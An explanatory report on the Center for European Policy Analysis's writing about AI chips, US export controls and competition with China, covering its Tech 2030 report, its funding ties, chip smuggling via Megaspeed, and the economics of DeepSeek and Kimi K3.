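# The Center for European Policy Analysis on AI, chips and competition with China

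## What is the Center for European Policy Analysis, and why does it see AI as a contest with China?

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) is a nonprofit think tank based in Washington, with offices in London and Brussels. It focuses on the alliance between the United States and Europe. CEPA's *Our Mission* page lists four programmes, covering democratic resilience, technology policy, transatlantic defence and defence technology. Kindora's *Center for European Policy Analysis*, a profile compiled from US tax filings, puts revenue and spending at about $5.1 million each in 2024.

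CEPA turned to China late. In the letter with which CEPA (2025) marked its twentieth anniversary, its president, Alina Polyakova, recalled that few people were talking about China when the center began. She now calls China a "full-spectrum challenge" to the United States and its allies. She argues that the war in Ukraine shows AI and autonomous weapons changing how armies fight, that democracies should define the world's digital infrastructure, and that the United States, whatever its advantages, cannot win the competition with China without allies, above all European ones. The letter thus treats AI as a question about the alliance, as does most of CEPA's writing on the subject.

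CEPA's Tech Policy Program, directed by Ronan Murphy, does most of this work. The *Tech Policy Program* page lists just under thirty people, most of them fellows, and describes the program's aim as aligning American and European policy on AI, export controls, encryption and data security. The program publishes analysis and holds events that bring officials and companies together.

### What carries CEPA's authority and what does not

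Most of the output is opinion. Bandwidth, CEPA's online journal on technology policy, ran thirty articles between 29 July and 1 October 2026, and its authors do not share one position. The summary of a 31 July article called growing Western engagement with Chinese biotechnology "dangerous". Eight weeks later, according to CEPA's listing, another article presented Western drugmakers and their Chinese partners as allies against cancer. A Bandwidth article is evidence of what its author thinks and of what the editor, William Echikson, thought worth publishing.

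Policy briefs and papers are longer and have endnotes, but they too usually have a named author, who is responsible for the argument. Summaries of closed events need more caution because they often report the discussion without saying who made which point. A report with CEPA itself in the byline comes closest to an institutional position. The main example on AI and China is *Tech 2030*, a "roadmap" for technology cooperation between Europe and the United States, published on 30 September 2025.

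Even that report has limited authority as a statement of CEPA's views. Members of CEPA's International Leadership Council, a senior advisory body, led the project, with former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt and Anja Manuel of the Aspen Strategy Group as co-chairs. According to a note at the end, the content does not necessarily reflect the specific views of any council member or adviser. CEPA also attaches its usual disclaimer that opinions are the authors' alone, even though CEPA itself is the report's author.

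### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

Much of the argument about China concerns hardware. An AI chip is a processor, such as Nvidia's H20 or H200, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs its chips but relies on a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips for other firms, to make them. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan.

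The foundry builds each chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch away or deposit material following that pattern. Shorter wavelengths print finer circuits. The most advanced chips need EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. The older method, DUV lithography, uses deep ultraviolet light. The best DUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips if the foundry exposes the same layer several times, but this costs more and creates more chances for error. *Tech 2030* credits ASML with a monopoly on "ultraviolet photolithography", but the monopoly covers only EUV, since the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon also sell DUV machines.

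After a chip is printed, a factory packages it by enclosing it and adding the connections that link it to other hardware. An August 2026 article in Bandwidth describes Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore as dominant in packaging, although much of the most demanding work for AI chips also happens in Taiwan. Other firms then build the chips into servers, and data centres run thousands of them together. This provides compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run AI models.

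A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that so few firms or countries control that they can cut others off. The standard example is ASML's lithography machines, which China has not found a way round. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in 2025 data that Chinese toolmakers keep gaining market share in equipment for etching, cleaning and depositing material, but that lithography remains one of China's weakest segments.

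Governments exploit chokepoints through export controls, which ban the sale of a product or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The US foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Since foundries everywhere use American tools and software, the rule can stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer. The MATCH Act, a 2026 US bill, would go further by pressing allies to adopt US limits on selling chipmaking tools to China.

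Two other terms concern software, which is much harder to stop at a border. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

### The premises of *Tech 2030*, and the evidence for them

*Tech 2030* rests on three claims: dependence on China threatens Western leadership in technology, only a partnership between the United States and Europe can provide independence from China, and division between the two partners helps Beijing. The paper presents a good deal of data alongside these claims, but little of it is relevant to them.

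As evidence that the West depends on China, CEPA points out that Brussels has put tariffs on Chinese electric cars and moved to phase Chinese equipment out of its telephone networks, that Washington restricts technology exports to China, and that President Trump called the Chinese AI company DeepSeek "a wake-up call". These examples show that governments are worried, but they don't show that the worry is justified. They also mix up different worries. American export controls exploit China's dependence on the West, and DeepSeek's success is a sign of Chinese competition, so neither shows how much the West depends on China. Critical minerals would be far better evidence, but *Tech 2030* gives no figure for China's share of any of them and cites a Brookings Institution article from 2022.

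The allies also share this worry less widely than the report suggests. As evidence of progress in removing the Chinese supplier Huawei from Western networks, CEPA cites a news story from August 2024. According to its headline, eleven EU countries had taken measures, out of the EU's 27 members.

The economic figures support a different proposition, that the two economies are closely tied. CEPA gives $1.3 trillion of transatlantic goods trade in 2023, an American surplus in services of $71.1 billion, and American direct investment in Europe of $113 billion in the information sector and $29.7 billion in hardware manufacturing. The general picture is sound. The details are shakier:

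- CEPA describes the $1.3 trillion as almost 40% more than US trade with China. That would put US-China trade at about $930 billion, when official US statistics show roughly $575 billion of goods trade for 2023. If anything, the slip undersells CEPA's point.
- The text dates the investment figures to 2024, but the endnote leads to US government data for 2023.
- Google's investment of "billions" in Poland supposedly amounts to an 8% increase in the country's GDP. Eight per cent of Polish output is more than $70 billion a year, an extraordinary return on a few billion.
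- The text has China opening a quantum-secured communication line between Beijing and Shanghai "last year". The source in the endnote is from September 2017.

None of these mistakes sinks the report, although the last one does make a Chinese advance look seven years fresher than it was.

CEPA gives no endnote for its claim that a US-Europe partnership is "the only way" to independence, though this is the claim that most needs one. To support it, CEPA would have to compare the partnership with other arrangements, and it doesn't. American designs and Dutch machines can't produce chips without foundries, and most foundry production is in Taiwan. Yet the passage proposing a semiconductor pact includes the United States, the EU and Britain but not Taiwan. Bandwidth has since published an article arguing that new Taiwanese plants in America, Japan and Europe will not end the world's dependence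 on the island. Even if a supply chain free of China needs both Europe and the United States, the two together may not be enough.

CEPA does explain how division between the allies would help Beijing. It argues that if they drift apart, they will end up with separate regulations, conflicting technical standards and barriers around data and computing power, which would slow innovation on both sides of the Atlantic and let China race ahead. That could well happen, but the report offers no case in which it did. There is also a reasonable argument that some duplication helps the allies by giving them alternative suppliers. Western telephone companies can replace Huawei partly because Europe has kept two large equipment makers of its own, Ericsson and Nokia.

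Digital sovereignty is the aim that Europe should control the technology it depends on, but people dispute whether this means excluding foreign suppliers. CEPA's *Tech 2030* argues that building up European capabilities can be good, but that a "protectionist creed" against outsiders would hold Europe back. The report also accepts that Europe should rely less on the United States, and that Washington has to restore trust that it will not cut Europe off from advanced technology. This seems to concede that depending on an ally is risky too, which is in tension with the idea that the alliance solves the problem of dependence.

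### What changed after 2023

CEPA's *Injecting Security into European Tech Policy*, a collection that Echikson edited two years earlier, in 2023, has five chapters by named authors. Its emphasis is different, opening with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and putting China second. Its main complaint is with the EU, which, Polyakova writes in the foreword, almost never considers security when it writes rules for technology.

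Björn Lundqvist's chapter on the Digital Markets Act shows how that argument worked. The act places special duties on the largest online platforms, nearly all of them American. One duty is to share certain data with business users and rival search engines. Lundqvist objected that the act has no exemption for companies from hostile countries, so Google might have to hand European search data to Russia's Yandex or China's Alibaba. An amendment adding that exemption could meet his objection.

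In 2025 CEPA was still criticising the same law, but for different reasons. *Tech 2030* urges the EU to consider its penalties "very carefully" because large fines would antagonise Washington and not make European firms more competitive. Russia was down to a few mentions, and topics from satellites to minerals were now framed as part of a race with China.

The politics had also changed. In 2023 Polyakova complained that the United States had ceded much of the leadership in technology policy to the EU, and Echikson treated the Trade and Technology Council, a standing forum for American and European officials, as the natural place to settle differences. *Tech 2030* considers another such forum unlikely and favors the G7 instead. Echikson also said in 2023 that both sides used the same term about China, "de-risking", which is the EU's word for reducing dangerous dependence on China without ending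 trade with it. *Tech 2030* does not use that term in its argument, preferring "independence".

Ylli Bajraktari and Lauren Naniche had already warned in the 2023 chapter on AI that China would win if the United States and the EU failed to work together. In 2025, CEPA adopted their view as a premise under its own name. *Tech 2030* thanks Bajraktari, among others.

### Money, industry and independence

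Reliable information about CEPA's donors is incomplete. Its supporters page thanks individuals, corporations, foundations and governments, and the foundation money is the easiest to trace. Grantable's *Center for European Policy Analysis* page, also built from tax filings, lists about $5 million from the Hirsch Family Foundation between 2020 and 2024, far more than from any other foundation. That total may be too high, as the list seems to include one payment of $445,000 twice. Larry Hirsch was chairman of CEPA's board in 2023. The National Endowment for Democracy gave about $499,000 over the same years, and *Tech 2030* relies on a report from that organisation for its account of how China uses technology to control its population. More recently, Carnegie Corporation's *Center for European Policy Analysis* (2026) entry records a three-year grant for work on democratic resilience in Europe.

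Corporate donations are harder to trace than foundation grants, because gifts made directly by a corporation do not appear in foundations' tax returns. According to CEPA's *Business Leadership Council* page, the council's members provide financial support and receive expert briefings and invitations to private dinners. This shows that businesses can fund CEPA through the council, but not how much any technology company pays.

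The personal ties are clearer. CEPA (2023) announced in November that Molly Montgomery, a director of public policy at Meta, had joined its board. *Tech 2030* lists Montgomery as a board member and thanks her for "advice and strategic guidance". The Digital Markets Act binds Meta, so the company has a direct interest in the report's advice to be lenient with penalties. CEPA also has a link to Google. The author's note to Elly Rostoum's Bandwidth article, *Chip Export Controls Don't Work*, describes Rostoum as a Google Public Policy Fellow with CEPA. A later CEPA biography, *Elly Rostoum*, gives the title as senior fellow and does not mention Google.

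CEPA says it "maintains a strict intellectual independence policy across all its projects and publications". According to its *Board of Directors* page, the board is responsible for safeguarding that independence. One of the board's members is a Meta employee.

*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates corporations, argues that technology firms fund think tanks because the analysis will mostly support their positions, even where every analyst is sincere. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with such funding, told SOMO that this attacked the messenger and evaded the substance, and that it would have reached the same conclusions without the money. Both claims can be true, because a company can fund people who already agree with it and never ask them to change a word. In research quoted by the online magazine Responsible Statecraft,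 Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas make a similar point about nuclear-weapons think tanks, that big funders influence "which questions are asked" and which groups of experts thrive.

The ties are useful for deciding which claims to check, but they cannot show that an argument is wrong. They are also poor evidence of motive when the interest is unclear. It is hard to see, for instance, what Google would gain from Rostoum's scepticism about chip controls. *Tech 2030* reports that some European technology companies spend up to a third of their engineering resources on complying with EU digital rules, but it names no company and gives no source. Because the figure is unsourced and suits Meta very well, it is a good claim to check first.

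CEPA exists to strengthen the transatlantic alliance, so its flagship report was unlikely to find that the alliance was optional. That mission is enough to explain the claim that only a transatlantic partnership can free the West from China, without appealing to donors' influence.

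## Do CEPA's authors think US export controls on AI chips work?

CEPA's authors disagree, partly because they want different things from the controls. A ban may slow China down today even if it doesn't stop China from building strong AI models, but it may also leave Washington with less leverage in ten years.

### Eitel's worry about the 2022 controls

In a 2023 CEPA policy brief, Matthew Eitel, an aide to CEPA's president, supported export controls against China but worried about how Washington was using them. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's ability to buy chips above a certain performance level and the machines for making them. The rules also limited the help that individual American citizens, as well as companies, could give Chinese chipmakers.

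The controls reach foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which Eitel explains using the case of Huawei. In 2019 the United States put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, a list of companies that American firms may supply only with a special licence. Huawei kept buying restricted technology from firms outside the United States, so by August 2020 Washington had extended the restriction to foreign-made goods that used American inputs and might end up with Huawei.

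Eitel objects that the rule is only as strong as the world's dependence on American technology, and that it gives companies a reason to end that dependence. A foreign supplier caught by the rule can give up either its Chinese customers or its American inputs. If enough suppliers give up the inputs, the rule covers less of the market and American firms lose sales. Eitel wanted Washington to offer allies incentives instead of coercing them. His model was the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when the Biden administration exempted European allies from the rule if they imposed their own sanctions.

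The logic is sound, but the brief has little evidence that the rule was driving American inputs out of chip supply chains. Eitel mentions that the memory maker YMTC planned to use domestic equipment and that Huawei had filed patents on EUV technology. Both are Chinese companies, and Beijing was pushing such companies towards self-reliance long before October 2022. Eitel himself dates "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan to dominate strategic supply chains, to 2015. He also proposed that Congress order a study of the rule's effect on supply chains, which was a good idea, since nobody could settle the argument without one.

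### What happened to American satellites

Eitel's historical evidence is the US restriction of satellite technology exports in the late 1990s, when American companies earned more than 60% of global satellite revenue. By 2005 the American share had fallen to 41%, American firms were losing more than $500 million a year, and China and other countries had found new suppliers.

The American share of the satellite business would probably have fallen from its peak even without export controls. In the late 1990s American manufacturers were building large fleets for two satellite-phone companies, Iridium and Globalstar. Iridium went bankrupt in 1999 and Globalstar in 2002, and the telecoms crash cut orders for commercial satellites generally.

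Eitel's own figures suggest that lost sales can account for only part of the drop of about 19 percentage points. If $500 million a year in lost sales explained the whole drop, the world market would have been worth only about $2.6 billion ($500 million divided by 0.19), but it was much bigger than that.

Still, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space did build satellites without American parts, which let customers launch them on Chinese rockets. It could do so because European industry already made good substitutes for those parts. A foundry today would find it much harder to drop American tools, so the satellite case is more a reason to worry about the long run than a forecast for the next few years.

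### Selling exemptions for 15%

By August 2025 policy was moving the other way. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within the Biden administration's limits. The Trump administration blocked it anyway in April 2025, then agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell such chips to China if they paid the US government 15% of the proceeds. Cytera and Rostoum were two of the five contributors who debated the deal in Bandwidth.

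The introduction to the debate presents the deal as a "clear-eyed realization" that controls are failing and attributes this view to CEPA's tech fellows in general, but only one of the five, Christopher Cytera, argues it. The introduction also suggests that Trump had lifted Biden's ban on the most advanced chips, but the ban stayed in place.

Cytera, an executive with three decades in electronics, thinks export controls are ineffective in the medium term and counterproductive in the long run, because the target country learns to engineer the product itself. If China is going to develop these chips anyway, he argues, American taxpayers might as well collect some revenue in the meantime. His example is Huawei's work on polar codes, an error-correction method used in 5G networks. But the industry adopted polar codes for 5G in 2016, three years before Washington put Huawei on the Entity List.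 The example shows that a Chinese company with enough money and the right academics can do first-rate engineering, but not that export controls sped anything up, because there were none on Huawei at the time.

Elly Rostoum, who wrote *Chip Export Controls Don't Work*, was the deal's harshest critic. She argues that it "guts" the controls' "original strategic purpose" by turning a security restriction into something a company can pay to bypass. She also expects it to influence allies, since the Dutch government has less reason to hold back ASML's machines if Washington sells permission to trade with China. Her criticism is consistent with her scepticism about controls, because one can think both that they leak badly and that selling exemptions makes them worse. Her comparison with colonial oil concessions is loose, as the holders of those concessions mostly paid royalties to the countries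 whose oil they were extracting.

Eitel, by then CEPA's chief of staff, saw a new way for the White House to bring companies into line with its priorities. He also set out the administration's reasoning that the more American chips China buys, the less its companies will want inferior domestic ones, and the longer its AI industry will stay "addicted" to American technology. He didn't quite endorse this theory, but it has the same premise as his 2023 brief, that Washington's power comes from dependence.

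William Echikson objected to the government's growing role in directing the chip industry. He warned that companies could end up having to buy overpriced, underperforming products because they were American. That is a fair worry about industrial policy, but it doesn't show whether the controls work.

### Did sales keep China dependent?

The idea that trade preserves leverage has support outside CEPA and the Trump administration. Eitel's 2023 brief cites Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, who wrote an article titled *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China*. In December 2025 the administration tested the idea on a much larger scale. According to *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, Trump decided on 8 December to allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers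 in return for a 25% charge.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put this into effect in January 2026. Until then, the bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It now considers applications one by one. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in the bureau's press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

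In August, Eitel had predicted that many people would call the 15% payment an unconstitutional tax on exports. Washington can collect the 25% as an import tariff instead, which is rather clever. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that under the January rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China, while shipments from other countries still face a presumption of refusal. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that tariffs on chips of the same performance rose at the same time.

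Introl calculated that the rule would let China buy up to 900,000 H200s or equivalents, but Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November, less than 5% of that number. Much of the resistance to the sales came from Beijing. On the day the bureau posted the rule, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already describing China as "rejecting" the H200. Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip there under licence.

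This counts against the theory that sales keep China dependent on US chips, because Beijing can choose not to depend on them. It also counts against Cytera's view. If controls were the main thing driving China towards its own chips, relaxing them should have eased the pressure, and it didn't. Cytera could reply that relaxing the controls came too late, since a government that Washington has cut off before would be foolish to rely on it again. That's plausible, but then neither controls nor sales can now do much to change China's course.

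### The roundtable's case for slowing China down

On 2 June 2026 CEPA held a private roundtable on these questions. The published summary, *From Washington to Veldhoven* (2026), describes controls on chokepoints as "vital to slowing China and preserving the US AI lead". A photograph shows Polyakova and Murphy of CEPA with Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, and Jonathan Hoganson, who runs ASML's government relations in the United States. The meeting was under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so outsiders can't tell whether a given claim came from an independent expert or from a company with billions at stake.

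According to the summary, the United States leads China by roughly six to eight months in the most advanced AI models because it has access to better chips. The summary gives no source or method for this estimate. Its figures on chipmaking equipment are even harder to use, because several participants put China's lag closer to two years than ten, while others thought it was a decade behind on EUV. Both could be true if the first group meant equipment in general, but the summary doesn't make clear whether they did.

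Participants thought that the lead was shrinking because Chinese firms smuggle chips and use distillation to approximate Western models cheaply. One proposed checking which country each chip is in and adopting "know your customer" rules, which require sellers to identify their buyers. The stated aim of the checks was only to create friction, and halving the compute that China can assemble would be "a major win".

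Some participants argued the opposite of Cytera. They considered Xi Jinping's faith in Chinese-made chips a mistake that helps the United States, because it makes Beijing less eager for American chips and so less likely to retaliate when Washington tightens the rules. Their advice was "Do not disturb this". The H200's reception fits the claim that Beijing is less eager for American chips. The claim that it is less likely to retaliate is riskier, since the summary itself lists pharmaceuticals, chemicals and machine tools among the industries where China could do so.

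### Megaspeed and the missing half

Five months later a scandal showed how many chips Chinese companies could still use. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Grunewald collects. It put them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security had confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But Chinese companies could still use chips that they only rented.

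US officials also suspect that some of the chips physically went to China. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Other cases are at least as suspicious. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred.

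Nvidia had long denied that smugglers were getting its chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence, but soon returned to the job. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smuggling was taking place.

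Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, closing both routes completely would give Washington roughly the roundtable's 50% cut. No government manages to close such routes completely, and Chinese companies would replace some of the lost compute with domestic chips or licensed H200s. The proposed location checks would also miss the rented chips in that estimate. A check can detect that a server has moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen, but not that engineers in China are using a server over the internet while it stays at its declared location in Malaysia. The customer rules matter more for preventing that kind of access.

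The US Commerce Department issued a rule on the rental route on 16 November 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule took effect immediately, but sellers with pending deals have 90 days to get the new licences.

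None of this was new. Eitel's 2023 brief already mentioned that Washington was looking at Chinese access to American cloud computing. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Commerce and Justice had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held off to avoid a "blow up" with China. Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". Reiners (2026), in the Bandwidth article *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, credits Huang with persuading Trump, almost single-handedly, to go easy on enforcement.

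This weakens the case that controls are bound to fail. The controls that failed between 2022 and 2026 had a large legal gap, and the US government was ambivalent about enforcing them. Stricter controls might have failed too, but nobody has tried them.

### What would halving China's compute achieve?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that even if enforcement improved, chip controls would largely fail to hold China back, because AI progress depends less and less on hardware alone. Developers find more efficient algorithms, and DeepSeek built a competitive model despite limited access to chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute but doubts that this matters as much as Washington thinks.

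A simple illustration helps here. Suppose that what a lab can do depends on its effective compute, meaning its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 6^t. A Chinese lab that loses half its chips is back where it started when

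6^t = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.39 years, or about 4.6 months.

A major win that wears off in under five months doesn't sound like much. But American labs are improving their algorithms during those months too. If both sides gain sixfold a year, the ratio between them is

(US compute × 6^t) / (½ × Chinese compute × 6^t).

The two 6^t terms cancel, so the American advantage stays double what it would have been for as long as the cut lasts. The Chinese lab recovers its old level after 4.6 months and reaches every later level 4.6 months late. Adding that delay to the roundtable's lead of six to eight months would give a lead of roughly eleven to thirteen months.

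The real delay could be shorter or longer. If the Chinese lab also doubled its remaining stock of chips every year, its effective compute would grow twelvefold a year and the delay would shrink to about 3.3 months. But researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a lab with half the chips may improve more slowly unless it can copy what others have found.

The calculation also leaves out the chips that run a finished model for its users. With half as many of these chips, a country can serve only about half as many people with the same model. Even small models need a lot of chips when millions of people use them. Chatham House, however, treats the spread of AI through society as another reason the best chips matter less, since small models can be useful too.

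Chatham House's alternative is to control several layers at once, including large training runs, cloud access and the use of finished models. Controlling cloud access seems sensible after Megaspeed, and Commerce's November rule partly does this. Restricting who may use finished models is less promising against China, because Washington cannot control models that Chinese companies train and run themselves.

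Congress may soon put stricter controls to the test. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congressional leaders plan to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, including the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months and target remote access. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad, much as the roundtable participant proposed.

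None of the three is law yet, and Commerce would enforce the chip rules. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

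## What do CEPA's authors make of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models?

CEPA's authors agree that Chinese AI models are good and cheap, but disagree about how Chinese companies built them under American chip controls and how risky the models are for users.

### DeepSeek as a market success

David Kirichenko, a freelance journalist, wrote CEPA's early article on DeepSeek just after Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in late January 2025. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, had released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Kirichenko found it ironic that a Chinese company under American restrictions had innovated through the market while large American companies gathered behind Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan that Trump had announced and that Kirichenko suspected might be a "bailout". He concludes that export controls may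 have failed or even "boomeranged" by forcing Chinese engineers to be efficient, and that world-class AI may not need huge sums.

The contrast between DeepSeek and Stargate offers little evidence about state backing, because both are private projects. Trump announced Stargate at the White House, but the money was supposed to come from private investors, chiefly SoftBank and OpenAI. DeepSeek, a much smaller project that did well by comparison, got its money from the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

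Kirichenko is also inconsistent about the hardware, first claiming that DeepSeek used "none" of the prohibited American chips and then reporting that it trained on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the 2022 controls, and Washington banned its sale there in October 2023. DeepSeek could have bought its chips legally before then, but it still relied on American hardware. Bômont and Rühlig (2025), in *Challenging US dominance*, argue that DeepSeek would not have achieved what it did without American hardware and research.

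The "boomerang" is harder to judge. Scarcity probably did push DeepSeek towards efficient methods, but the same methods on more chips would have produced a better model. Liang seems to have agreed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes him as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### What the $6 million paid for

Kirichenko reports a training cost of "under $6m". The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and it is for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, not for R1 itself. The calculation multiplies the hours that the chips (GPUs) ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

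| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on general text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

According to the report itself, the total excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The total also leaves out salaries and the extra training that produced R1. Training such a model also requires access to a large cluster. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would have had to run for about 57 days. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $61 million to buy, eleven times the headline figure.

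Some people doubted the number of hours as well, but it is plausible. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of a model's parameters at a time, in this case 37 billion out of 671 billion. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

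That comes to about 330 trillion operations a second per chip over 2.788 million GPU hours. The rate is roughly a third of the H800's rated maximum at standard precision, which is normal for a big training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas and gets 2.5 million hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, about eleven times as many as V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also about eleven times the 37 billion that V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. V3's mixture of experts, a technique that was already several years old, could therefore account for nearly all of the saving in GPU hours. Pajot (2025), in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, calls DeepSeek less a revolution than "a significant optimization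 of existing technologies", which seems right.

Kirichenko's claim that followers can copy pioneers "between 10 to 100 times cheaper" also needs a baseline. *LLMs4All* (2025) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $50–100 million, which would make V3 about 9 to 18 times cheaper. But GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, while the later *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the gain at about sixfold a year. Over 21 months, those rates would reduce the compute needed to match GPT-4 by a factor of about 6 (2^(21/8) ≈ 6) or 23 (6^1.75 ≈ 23). V3's saving falls between those estimates. V3 was also better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek may have been somewhat ahead of the trend, but not far ahead.

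Cheap training also doesn't guarantee a cheap product. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the center found that the DeepSeek models did worse on nearly all the benchmarks and cost more.

### Kimi K3 and the charge of copying

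In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Some people in Washington wanted to ban Chinese open-weight models. Writing for CEPA that summer, Marta Granados Hernández and Ian Hoerr said the case for a ban rested on claims that Chinese companies had built the models on stolen American technology and that the models were a security risk.

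The theft claim is mainly about distillation. The Jamestown Foundation reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of it in February 2026, and that the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" in April. The summary of CEPA's June roundtable calls the practice "model distillation attacks". Kevin Allison, a CEPA fellow who contributed to *AI Safety* by Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers it theft of intellectual property. Allison expected the accusation to cause tension at the coming Trump-Xi summit, but didn't say whether it was true.

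To distil a competitor's model (the "teacher"), a company sends it many questions and trains its own model (the "student") to produce similar answers. If the questions are about programming, the student can learn how the teacher plans, writes and corrects code. It doesn't get the teacher's parameters, design or original training data, and it learns little about tasks the questions don't cover. The student also has to be capable to begin with. Pre-training took almost 96% of V3's GPU hours, and distillation mostly helps with the later stages, although those can improve a model a great deal for the compute they use. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds, citing Anthropic, that distilling at scale still takes substantial compute.

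The charge is probably only partly true of R1. Laura Caroli explains in CSIS's *DeepSeek* that the company applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to V3 and then trained it further in other ways, which goes well beyond imitation. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleges that Moonshot used both Anthropic's models and export-controlled chips for K3. *Kimi K3*, an analysis in Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, credits Moonshot with scaling up data, algorithms and architecture. K3 also came first in a ranking for building web interfaces, and a model wouldn't normally outperform the models it learned from through imitation alone. Moonshot may still have distilled Claude as well.

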